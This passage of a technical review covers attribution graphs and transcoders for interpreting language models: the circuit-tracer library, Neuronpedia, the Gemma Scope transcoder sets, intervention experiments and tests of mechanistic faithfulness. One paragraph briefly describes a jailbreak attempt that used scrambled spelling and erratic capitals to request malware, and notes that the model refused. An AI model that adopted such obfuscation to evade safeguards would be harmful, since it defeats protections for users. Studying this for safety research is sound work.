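Hanna and colleagues demonstrate this step with the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer already make up 95% of the probability. When the model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%, the graph therefore also includes several much less likely answers.

This default is less suited to comparing two answers. For example, someone studying grammar may want to know why a model prefers "are" to "is" after "The keys on the cabinet", but much of what raises one verb's score also raises the other's. Since version 0.4.0 (February 2026), users can trace back from the difference between the two scores, which cancels out the shared causes, or from any other direction in the residual stream.

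Longer prompts have more active features to trace back from, and the table of effects between them grows with the square of the prompt's length. By default, the library traces back from at most 7,500 features, in batches of 256. With a hundred active features per token, a prompt would reach this cap at about 75 tokens. Users can change the cap, or save GPU memory by moving parts of the model to ordinary memory or disk during the computation. In August 2025, Neuronpedia had a stricter limit of 64 tokens for Qwen3 4B (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*), which is enough for a factual question but not for most conversations with a chatbot.

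The user then sets the pruning thresholds. The command-line defaults are Anthropic's 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, though the example in the library's paper uses 0.95 for edges. Because pruning comes after attribution, users can save the full graph and try several thresholds without running the model again. The links to Hanna and colleagues' example graphs open at pruning thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7, which suggests that graphs pruned at 0.8 can still be too crowded to read comfortably.

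### Reading and labeling it

The library uses the interface that Anthropic built for its papers. The user clicks through the graph, types in labels and pins the important nodes to a separate pane, which becomes the final diagram. Holding the G key while clicking several pinned nodes merges them into a supernode. The page's URL contains the pins, labels and groups, so the user can share the diagram by sending a link.

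Neuronpedia also provides feature labels written by a language model, which the local version lacks. Its older labeling method often failed on features that promote a particular next token. In Lin's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used that method to label a feature "citation numbers". The token after the strongest activation was "8" in every passage, so a newer method that also uses the following tokens labeled the feature "say 8". Lin warns that the newer method may be worse at finding subtle patterns that extend over longer texts.

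In November 2025, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced that the site now shows replacement and completeness scores for both the graph and the user's diagram. This is useful because Anthropic's papers don't give completeness for their final diagrams. A user should check the scores before labeling anything, because Lindsey and colleagues found that error nodes often block the important paths. The update also added a "Remix" button for running an edited prompt. For Gemma 2 2B, the button can also switch between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, so the user can check whether a finding depends on that choice.

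### Changing a feature and running the model again

An intervention consists of four numbers: the layer, the token position, the feature's index and its new value. For example, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5 at position 3. The library returns the new scores for the next token and the new activations of the other features. The user can therefore check both the answer and the changes in intermediate features against the graph. The library can also keep the change in place while the model writes a longer text.

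Users can do this without first making a graph, which helps them test features they found in some other way. Neuronpedia added interventions for Gemma 2 2B in August 2025 and for Qwen3 4B that November.

### Dallas and Oakland

Hanna and colleagues tested the library by reproducing two of Anthropic's findings in Gemma 2 2B. The first prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Using the cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features, they found Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin", as Anthropic had in Claude. When they replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt, they found California features. If these features determine which state's capital the model names, replacing the Texas features with the California ones should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

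They multiplied the Texas features at "Dallas" by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values, restricting the intervention to layers 16–21. The five likeliest next tokens changed as follows:

| Before | Probability | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | Sacramento | 30.3% |
| not | 7.7% | San | 11.2% |
| the | 5.3% | Austin | 8.7% |
| Texas | 4.1% | not | 7.7% |
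| Fort | 3.6% | the | 4.1% |

This supports the two-step account, since the most likely answer became the new state's capital and not just the state's name. But multiplying features by −4 and 10 takes them far outside their normal range, and Hanna and colleagues don't report what equally large changes to unrelated features would do. "Austin" also still had a probability of 8.7%. Some of that probability may come from a route that bypasses the Texas features, like the shortcut Anthropic found in Claude.

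Two inconsistencies make the experiment harder to repeat exactly. The results chart gives the prompt as "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The Neuronpedia graph that Hanna and colleagues link to uses Google DeepMind's per-layer transcoders, while the text describes cross-layer ones.

Lin tried a similar test on Neuronpedia, weakening one supernode at a time. Weakening the "capital" supernode made the model answer "Texas", and weakening the "Texas" supernode made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. In each case, only one of the two steps, identifying the state and naming its capital, failed. Lin calls this "pretty strong evidence" for the circuit, though not proof.

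### Michael Jordan in Spanish

The second prompt was "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which is Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays". Hanna and colleagues used Google DeepMind's per-layer transcoders this time, and found separate groups of features for basketball and for Spanish. They set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values at every position after the start marker while the model wrote a continuation. This changed the continuation from "baloncesto en la NBA" to "basket for the Boston Celtics". The model switched to English but stayed on basketball, as one would expect if the topic and the language have separate features.

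This is weaker evidence than the Dallas experiment. Hanna and colleagues show only one continuation for each condition, and they label the group "Spanish / non-English text" in the linked graph. Suppressing features that respond to any foreign language would also produce English. Replacing the Spanish features with French ones would better test whether the original features stand for Spanish in particular.

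### Which models have transcoders

These are the main sets that work with the library:

| Model | Transcoders | Trained by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Per-layer | Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Cross-layer, 426,000 or 2.5 million features | Hanna and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Per-layer, and cross-layer with 524,000 features | Hanna and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer | Hanna and colleagues |
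| Qwen3 | Cross-layer | BlueLightAI |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Cross-layer | Not stated |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Per-layer, TopK | Zhao and colleagues at Meta |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Per-layer, and cross-layer for the two smallest | Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope 2) |

*Circuit Tracer Transcoders*, by Hanna and Piotrowski, lists about 98,000 features per layer for the larger cross-layer set for Gemma 2. The Qwen3 sets that Hanna and colleagues trained have 163,840 per layer, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The library's documentation doesn't name who trained the GPT-OSS set, but it was probably one of Hanna and colleagues, because the set is on the same Hugging Face account as their other cross-layer transcoders. Hansen published the BlueLightAI sets. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced support for Meta's sets in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse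 Transformers*.

The licences for these sets differ. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists open licences for the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 transcoders it used, but relied on the creator's permission to use the cross-layer sets for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2.

Researchers who train their own transcoders can add them by uploading the weights, a configuration file and the passages that activate each feature. Since version 0.5.0, they can keep the passages on their own computers. Neuronpedia also accepts graphs made with other software and has displayed one each from Goodfire and EleutherAI.

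### What Gemma Scope and its successor contributed

*Gemma Scope* (2024), by Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, mainly presents sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. An appendix describes only one suite of transcoders, for the 2B base model. Neuronpedia's first public graphs used this suite.

At equal sparsity, the suite's transcoders increased the model's loss more than autoencoders on the MLP outputs did, the opposite of what Dunefsky and colleagues had found in other models. Lieberum and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Transcoders may scale less well to larger models or to Gemma's gated MLPs, which multiply two sets of neuron activations together. The JumpReLU function may help autoencoders more than transcoders. Or one of the two groups may have made a coding mistake. The 2024 transcoder paper's favourable result may therefore not hold for modern models,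 but only transcoders could provide the connections that the graphs need.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, announced on 19 December 2025, covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, in both base and chat versions. The largest has 27 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the largest Qwen3 model with transcoders. DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for the project and trained more than a trillion parameters, including those in the autoencoders. The chat versions are useful for studying refusals and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). DeepMind made the transcoders for the chat versions by further training the base models' transcoders on Gemma's responses to users.

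McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. To save time, they started from features already trained for single layers, leaving out features from later layers that were too similar to ones already chosen from earlier layers. They compared graphs for one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", in the 1B chat model. The cross-layer graph needed fewer features than the single-layer graph to account for a given share of the influence. Skip connections, which are linear shortcuts around the sparse features, also reduced the number needed with both kinds of transcoder.

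For graphs, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the per-layer sets with skip connections, calling the connections "strictly beneficial". The joint report had found that they mostly didn't improve replacement scores on GPT-2. Both results can be right, because McDougall and colleagues measured how few features carry most of the influence, while the replacement score measures how much of it comes from errors. But their result comes from one prompt, which is little evidence for a general recommendation. DeepMind also suggests using about 16,000 features per layer instead of 262,000 when computing power is limited, though the analysis will be less detailed.

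circuit-tracer could load the new transcoders from 8 January 2026. At first it could display graphs only for the 270M model and some versions of the 1B model, because the passages that activate each feature weren't yet available for the others. Neuronpedia began offering Gemma 3 graphs later that month.

### Maintenance and use since the release

Version 0.3.1, released on 14 January 2026, corrected how the library computed error nodes for transcoders with skip connections. The error should be the MLP's output minus the contributions of both the features and the skip connection, but the library had subtracted only the features' contribution. Suppose the output is $(3, 1)$, the features contribute $(1, 1)$ and the skip connection contributes $(1.5, 0.2)$. The correct error is $(0.5, -0.2)$, but the older version gave $(2, 0)$. The mistake made error nodes look more important than they were,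 so replacement scores from the affected graphs are probably too low. It affected Gemma 3 graphs and some Llama 3.2 1B graphs, which need to be recomputed if they are still in use.

Hanna and colleagues' paper links to the library under the GitHub account safety-research, but the library has since officially become a Decode Research project. Decode Research announced this in the notes for version 0.4.0, on 23 February 2026, and the recommended citation points to Decode Research. Hanna still works on the library, and outside users have contributed too, including one who wrote the option to trace back from a difference between two scores.

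Most Python users install software from PyPI. Its page for Hanna and colleagues' library shows that version 0.5.0 came from a fork, or separate copy, on a GitHub account called Caerii. Decode Research's own version 0.5.0 has a different commit identifier, so the code may not be identical, and its release notes don't mention the fork. There is no sign that the fork is harmful, but researchers who need to know exactly which code they ran should install the library from Decode Research's repository.

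Version 0.5.0, dated 18 April 2026, appears to be the latest. In November 2026, the menu on Neuronpedia still dated the last circuit-tracing update to April, and the site's newsletters since April had mostly featured other interpretability tools. The site has moved to new software for running models, called interp-engine. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, reports that it now handles all of the site's production work, including circuit tracing.

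The published usage figures are old and cover only graphs made on Neuronpedia. They leave out graphs that researchers made on their own computers, which are more likely to be part of serious projects. Neuronpedia users had made almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June 2025, about two weeks after the release, and the joint report gave a total of over 7,000 in early August. The rate fell from roughly 330 graphs a day to about 40, so much of the early use was probably curiosity.

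## Checking whether a graph shows the model's real mechanism

The local replacement model matches the original model's output by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two models take the same steps. Researchers have to test separately whether the steps agree, a property called mechanistic faithfulness.

Leaving out the error vectors makes the outputs harder to match, but a match still doesn't show that the mechanism is the same. *DifFRACT* replaced all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders, without corrections. On 512 prompts, the images kept the layout, objects and style of the originals and differed mainly in fine detail. The transcoders evidently preserve most of the information needed for an image, but this comparison can't show whether they process it the way the original MLPs do.

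*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many different algorithms put a list in the same order. A transcoder has less freedom because it has to match the model after every layer, and two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step are probably running the same algorithm. But Olah also built an example in which a transcoder uses a different mechanism from the model within a single layer.

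The model in Olah's example takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, each computed as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A transcoder trained on random inputs finds these two features for each number. Olah then made one particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear 5% of the time. The transcoder learned a feature that detects $p$ and outputs $p$, and its ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they stayed off on that input. One active feature thus replaced three. But the model doesn't treat $p$ specially, so the transcoder had memorised something that the model hadn't. The effect needed both a repeated input and a penalty on active features. Transcoders for language models have such a penalty, and their training text contains many repeated passages.

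### Changing a feature in the original model

To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activation, insert its changed contribution into the original model's MLP outputs, and see how later features and the output respond. They keep the attention patterns from the unchanged run. To suppress a feature, they usually set its activation to the negative of its original value.

When researchers intervene on a cross-layer feature, the result depends on where they insert the change. Suppose a feature writes one unit to layer 2 and one to layer 3, and the original model's layer 3 produces its unit in response to layer 2. Adding a unit at each layer during the run will then produce two units at layer 3, one from the model's own response and one from the intervention.

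Constrained patching avoids this double counting. The researchers choose a range of layers, compute the changed MLP outputs for the whole range in advance, and hold them fixed. The model runs normally only after the range ends. If they patch a layer-1 feature over layers 1 to 5, a layer-3 feature may change, but its change can't affect the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5.

Iterative patching recomputes the features layer by layer, which allows such knock-on effects inside the range. However, the transcoder produces these effects, not the original model, and errors build up with each recomputation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use constrained patching to check the links in a graph.

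Some confirmed links are weak evidence. Suppose the graph shows that feature A raises B, B raises C, and C raises the score of a word. Suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, because with attention fixed, the link between them is A's decoder multiplied by B's encoder. If C and the word's score also fall, that is stronger evidence, because those effects pass through the original model's MLPs. Features on separate paths should also stay roughly the same.

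The addition graph for 36+59 passes this test. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. This suppression weakened the lookup features for 6 and 9 and the later features for sums ending in 5, but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the magnitude path without affecting the last-digit path.

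The graph implied that the last digit would go wrong while the tens digit stayed the same, and both answers, 98 and 91, fit. It didn't imply which wrong digit would appear, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the particular digits. The 98 could suggest that the model had added 9 to itself, since 9+9 ends in 8. But by the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should have given an answer ending in 2, since 6+6 ends in 2, and it gave 91.

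Most of their tests are coarse. They change all the features in a supernode together, check whether the effects go in the expected direction, and report the range of layers with the largest effect. They also adjust the strength of the change. In the acronym example, suppressing the single "say \_A" feature at the usual strength of −1 barely affected the output, but −5 had a clear effect. Choosing the layers and strength after seeing the results makes a positive result easier to get. Testing randomly chosen active features across the same settings would show how much this choice matters.

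A graph can also support more precise predictions. In the same example, the features for "Analytics" act mainly through other features from layer 13 onwards. If the researchers start patching at layer 1 and extend the range to later layers, the effect on the output should level off before layer 13 and then shrink, because the patch increasingly blocks the later features from responding. A curve of that shape is less likely to arise by chance than a single drop in the score.

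The results of a check also depend on the kind of intervention. *FlyHack* (2026) tested two attribution methods on a vision model whose connections follow a map of a real brain's wiring. It compared their scores with the effect of removing each connection in turn, by setting its signal to zero, to an average value, or to its value on a different input. The important connections ranked highly with all three replacements, but the scores were a meaningful guide to the size of the effects only for the replacement they were designed for. The paper didn't test transcoder graphs, but the same caution probably applies to them. It's safer to use a graph to compare which features matter most than to expect an edge weight to match a measured effect.

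### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also switched off each feature in their graphs in turn, on 20 prompts, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A feature's influence score predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and its activation predicted it worst, which supports pruning by influence.

They then compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with how much the second feature changed when they switched off the first. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.72, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Pairs with high influence in the graph therefore tended to have large effects in the model. This is a good result, but it overstates the agreement for two reasons. The comparison used absolute values, so a pair could count as agreeing even if the graph had the wrong sign.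 It also included pairs joined by a direct edge, whose effects are almost automatic.

A harder test, on the 18-layer model, compared the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same change in both and measured how the activations at each later layer shifted. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, even a shift of the best possible size has an error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so most of the error at that layer comes from the shift's direction rather than its size.

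Over more layers, the directions drifted apart and the sizes diverged much more. The largest transcoders did worst on size and seemed to do slightly worse on direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes diverge because the replacement model freezes normalisation, which in the original model would rescale a vector that had grown. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines, so the drift in direction isn't specific to the cross-layer design.

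These results justify trusting a graph more for effects a few layers after a change than for more distant effects. They are compatible with the successful case studies, which mostly test whether a group of features becomes more or less active.

### Explanations that go missing

Error nodes are the most visible failure. In one attempted jailbreak, a user used scrambled spelling and erratic capitals to ask for malware, and the model refused. The graph contained refusal features at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace how the model had recognised the request. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. This is a practical problem for safety research because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

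A score for the whole graph can hide this failure, since the errors may be concentrated on the few words that matter. It's worth checking the error nodes at those words separately.

Inactive features are harder to notice because the graph doesn't show them. Claude has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names and questions suppress them. To explain why Claude confidently makes something up about a particular person, we need to know why those "can't answer" features were inactive.

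Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking for features active on at least one prompt in each pair, which they could then add to the graph. This approach works when a researcher already suspects what is missing, but it gives up some of the method's main advantage, its ability to reveal mechanisms nobody had thought of. They suggest searching for inactive features that would switch on if a single other feature were removed, but haven't shown that this works.

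### Features that are too narrow

Nodes can also be missing because of how transcoders divide up concepts. For example, Claude's transcoder has no single "say during" feature. Dividing concepts this way creates near-duplicates that researchers have to group by hand. It also makes generalisation hard to check, because two prompts may use the same mechanism through different narrow features. Suppressing one of these features may have little effect even if the concept as a whole is essential.

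In a related failure, called feature absorption, a narrow feature replaces a broader one on some inputs. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that excludes New York and Los Angeles. In a graph for a prompt about New York, the general feature would be absent, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model hadn't treated New York as a US city. They hope that hierarchical dictionaries, which learn broad and narrow features together, will help. A smaller transcoder would have broader features, but it would also miss more of the computation.

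### Geometry and algorithms

Some concepts may not divide naturally into separate features. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. For example, they cite Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers on something like a helix. A number's position along the helix gives its size, and its position around the helix gives information such as its last digit.

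On such a shape, a model can add by rotating. If each digit is worth 36 degrees, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. The model can therefore find the last digit of 6+9 without a feature for that pair. Graphs of addition show lookup features for different combinations of digits instead of the rotation, because training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not for preserving shape.

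The lookup features aren't clearly wrong. Olah distinguishes unfaithfulness from a lack of simplicity, and says that many discrete features might accurately approximate a continuous shape. A graph made of such features would be harder to understand but not necessarily misleading. The geometric account is also incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues found features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, which rotations don't describe.

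More recent evidence suggests that the two accounts can overlap. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP, whose outputs have a periodic structure like that of the helix. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, by Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski, found closely matching features in three open transcoders. Removing the features' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. At least in this case, the transcoder features corresponded to units that the model really uses, though a list of them doesn't show the shape they form together.

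A graph also covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call it an execution trace, a record of one run of a program. It can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. To find the general algorithm, researchers have to study many related prompts, and they have no established way to merge the graphs automatically.

### Are cross-layer transcoders rewarded for taking shortcuts?

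Cross-layer features can hide steps in the model's computation even when the graph has few errors, as they did with the exchange between the Copenhagen and Denmark features. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* that the training objective encourages such omissions.

They built a small model by hand so that they would know its real mechanism. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

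$$(a \;\mathrm{XOR}\; b) \;\mathrm{AND}\; (c \;\mathrm{XOR}\; d)$$

XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$ and the same pair for $c$ and $d$. If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of the first two neurons outputs 1, and otherwise both output 0. The second layer adds all four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies another ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if both pairs differ. The model must therefore compute both XORs before it can combine them.

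A per-layer transcoder learned both steps. A cross-layer transcoder also reproduced every output perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no second-layer features. Instead, eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four of them recognised the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer. Cutting the connection between the layers in the original model stops it from computing the answer, yet the transcoder's graph would show no such connection.

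This happens because writing to another layer adds little to the sparsity penalty once a feature is active. Anthropic's penalty depends on the joint length of a feature's decoders, which grows only with the square root of the number of layers if the feature writes equally to each. Suppose a feature that writes to one layer has an input of 1 to the tanh function, and so a penalty of 0.76. Writing equally to two layers raises the penalty to $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.89$, while using a separate feature for each layer brings the total to 1.52. The shortcut therefore has a lower penalty whether or not the model really computes the result in one step.

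The same freedom weakens Olah's reason for thinking that transcoders can't diverge far from the model's mechanism. A cross-layer feature can predict a later layer's output without reading the steps in between, so matching every layer's output constrains the transcoder's mechanism less.

The evidence from real language models is less direct. When Lange and colleagues trained both designs on GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. The per-layer transcoders, also trained jointly, had active features spread fairly evenly across layers. In graphs of Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer features' direct contribution to the top answer came from the first two layers. But cross-layer features are supposed to represent a persistent concept once, where it first appears, so even a faithful transcoder should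 show some concentration in early layers.

The MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised, is a more telling case. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph includes one group of features for words related to selling and another for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 other prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing these features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

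They found no counterpart to the verb features in the cross-layer graph, which linked the answer mostly to early features for individual words. The per-layer graph suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorisation, while the cross-layer graph suggests that it just memorised the text. The interventions are good evidence that the verb features matter, but, as Lange and colleagues acknowledge, they don't prove that the rest of the per-layer graph is right. Another possible explanation, based on Olah's example, is that the transcoder memorised a passage it had seen many times in training.

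One reader of the post objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. This reader suggested giving the toy model inputs other than +1 and −1, to see whether the lookup table would fail where the real mechanism works. Lange liked the test but disagreed with the objection, because two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers. Another reader thought the licence example might show only that this transcoder had missed one feature.

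Lange and colleagues thought the most promising fix was to penalise each layer's decoder separately, but this had made little difference when Hansen tried it for Qwen 3. How decoders are penalised may therefore be only part of the explanation. Other proposals, such as letting features write only to the next five layers, were untested when the post appeared. Michael Hanna and Joshua Batson, of Anthropic, gave the researchers feedback before publication, and the 2026 ICML conference lists a paper version, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*.

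*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* adds some preliminary support. In two open cross-layer transcoders, features that more closely resembled a single neuron tended to write a smaller share of their output to later layers, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections aren't faithful. But a feature that the model really builds up over several layers would also be unlikely to match a single neuron, so the correlation alone can't show whether the cross-layer connections are shortcuts or represent such features, as they were designed to.

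### Newer tests of faithfulness

Switching to per-layer transcoders doesn't remove the problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared each MLP's Jacobian with that of its per-layer transcoder. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, so it captures part of how a layer works as well as what it outputs. They measured agreement by the cosine similarity of the two tables, following *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

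Olah's example shows what this can detect. On the repeated input, each of the first three outputs of the real model depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, the memorised feature makes each of them depend on all three inputs equally:

$$J_{\text{model}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

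The cosine similarity is $3/(\sqrt{3} \times 3) \approx 0.58$, even though both can give exactly the same output.

For Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3. Neuron-like features, whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single neuron, reached about 0.3 on their own, while the rest reached only about 0.05. The neuron-like features were also more stable. When the researchers trained two transcoders with about a million features each from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features closely recurred, and nearly half of these were neuron-like. A graph may therefore include features that another training run wouldn't have produced.

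This is serious evidence against treating every feature as part of the model, but it doesn't show that 70% of a typical graph is wrong. The Jacobian describes only the effects of very small changes, and the paper didn't test faithfulness under larger interventions. Olah also expects superposition to add irrelevant effects to a model's Jacobian, so a good transcoder shouldn't match it perfectly, and nobody knows what score to aim for. Adding a penalty for Jacobian mismatch mostly removed the memorised feature in his toy model, though he describes the result as very preliminary.

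Researchers can also build a model whose true units are known. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), each MLP's output is by design a sum of a few vectors, one per active neuron. A transcoder's learned vectors had 52.6% higher cosine similarity to the true vectors than a sparse autoencoder's did. This supports using transcoders over autoencoders, but it only tests whether they recover the right units, not whether a graph connects them correctly.

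Arora and colleagues test circuits in the original model in two ways. In the first test, they check whether the behaviour survives with only the circuit's neurons. In the second, they set those neurons to their averages and keep everything else. If the behaviour still survives, the model has another route that the circuit missed. For verb agreement, a circuit of about 200 neurons did almost perfectly on both tests. The second test would be a useful addition to transcoder studies, which often find several paths to the same answer.

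### Accepting or rejecting a trace

It's best to judge each claim in a graph separately, because one path may hold up while another doesn't. These checks cover the main failures:

1. Look at the replacement score and at the error nodes on the words that matter. If errors supply most of the influence there, reject any explanation that depends on those words.
2. Before intervening, write down which features should change, which should stay the same, and what result would count against the explanation. Hanna and Ameisen did something similar in their planning study. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, they required a planning feature to predict the word before the model produced it and to have a causal effect on that word.
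3. Require effects beyond the first link, including on the output. A change in the next feature alone is too close to automatic to count.
4. Give random active features the same strengths and layer ranges. If they have similar effects, the result isn't specific to the proposed mechanism.
5. Compare the prompt with a similar one on which the model behaves differently, and check for features that are active only on the second.
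6. Repeat the trace on several prompts before describing a general mechanism. If that isn't possible, limit the claim to the prompt tested.
7. For a claim that the model skips or includes an intermediate step, compare cross-layer and per-layer graphs. If they disagree, suppress the disputed step in the original model, and leave the question open if the result is unclear.

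## Who extended the tools, and what they found

Follow-up work has changed what the graphs explain, which models they cover and what people use them for. Some researchers ran the released library, some wrote their own code, and some used only the ideas. The largest gap was in explaining how attention patterns form, since the method fixes every pattern before it draws a graph.

### What a graph misses when attention is frozen

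One prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". In the original graph, a strong edge runs from "Sally" features on the earlier word to the output. This shows that the model copied the name, which is easy to guess without the graph. The graph can't show why the model attended to "Sally" and not to some other word.

The gap is worse for multiple-choice questions. When asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers B. The graph has an edge from the letter "B" to the answer, but it leaves out how the model uses its knowledge of history to decide which letter to attend to.

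### Anthropic's remedy

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain where a head attends by breaking its score into pairs of features. If the vectors at the position that is looking (the query) and the position it might look at (the key) are each a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, (v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

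Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query, $a_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the key, and $W_{QK}$ is $W_Q^\top W_K$. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the bracketed term is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

Ge and colleagues had used this expansion on GPT-2 in 2024. Anthropic added a systematic way to find the heads that matter for a given edge. Finding these heads is hard with transcoders because an edge can span many layers and pass through many chains of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal crossing five layers can go through one head or none at each layer, so it has $13^5$ = 371,293 possible routes, before counting the positions in between.

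Kamath and colleagues therefore put features at every layer, using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. The contribution of head $h$ to an edge from $s$ to $t$ is then

$$a_s\, a_t\, (v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s)\, A^h_{ts}$$

where $A^h_{ts}$ is the head's attention weight. The drawback is that this gives up transcoders. Edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may be hard to interpret or hold only for the prompt at hand. The team had also tried sparse replacements for the attention layers, and autoencoders on the attention outputs alongside ordinary transcoders. Both accumulated so much error across layers that error nodes dominated the graphs.

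With the new method, the researchers found two steps in the Sally example. At the first "Sally", heads match "first name" features with "title before a name" features on "Aunt", and carry over the information that Sally is an aunt. At the second "Aunt", a small set of heads attends to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally", but only inside the attention scores of the important heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. The researchers had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this result, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads, probably because those heads otherwise compensate.

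In the multiple-choice example, the heads tend to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and attend more strongly when the context requires a choice. The researchers tested this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to A or C. But error nodes obscured much of how the model arrives at the "correct answer" features, so its knowledge of the date remains largely unexplained.

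The most surprising result came from asking the model whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set when they clash. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seem to check sums such as 18+5=23. An ordinary graph can't show which set of heads was responsible, because it adds up the heads behind each edge.

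The method explains attention scores but not the final attention pattern, in which each position's share also depends on how the others scored. A head may therefore attend to a word mainly because the alternatives scored low, and finding such cases still takes manual inspection. The examples also come from a model that outsiders can't run.

### Remedies from outside Anthropic

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (April 2025), from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan, describes Lorsa, a sparse substitute for an attention layer, much as a transcoder is a sparse substitute for an MLP. The researchers trained Lorsa and transcoders on a two-layer model and got a clear graph of induction, the kind of copying in the Sally example. The model was too limited to show much else. The paper came out before Anthropic's library and mentions cross-layer transcoders only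 as something to try next.

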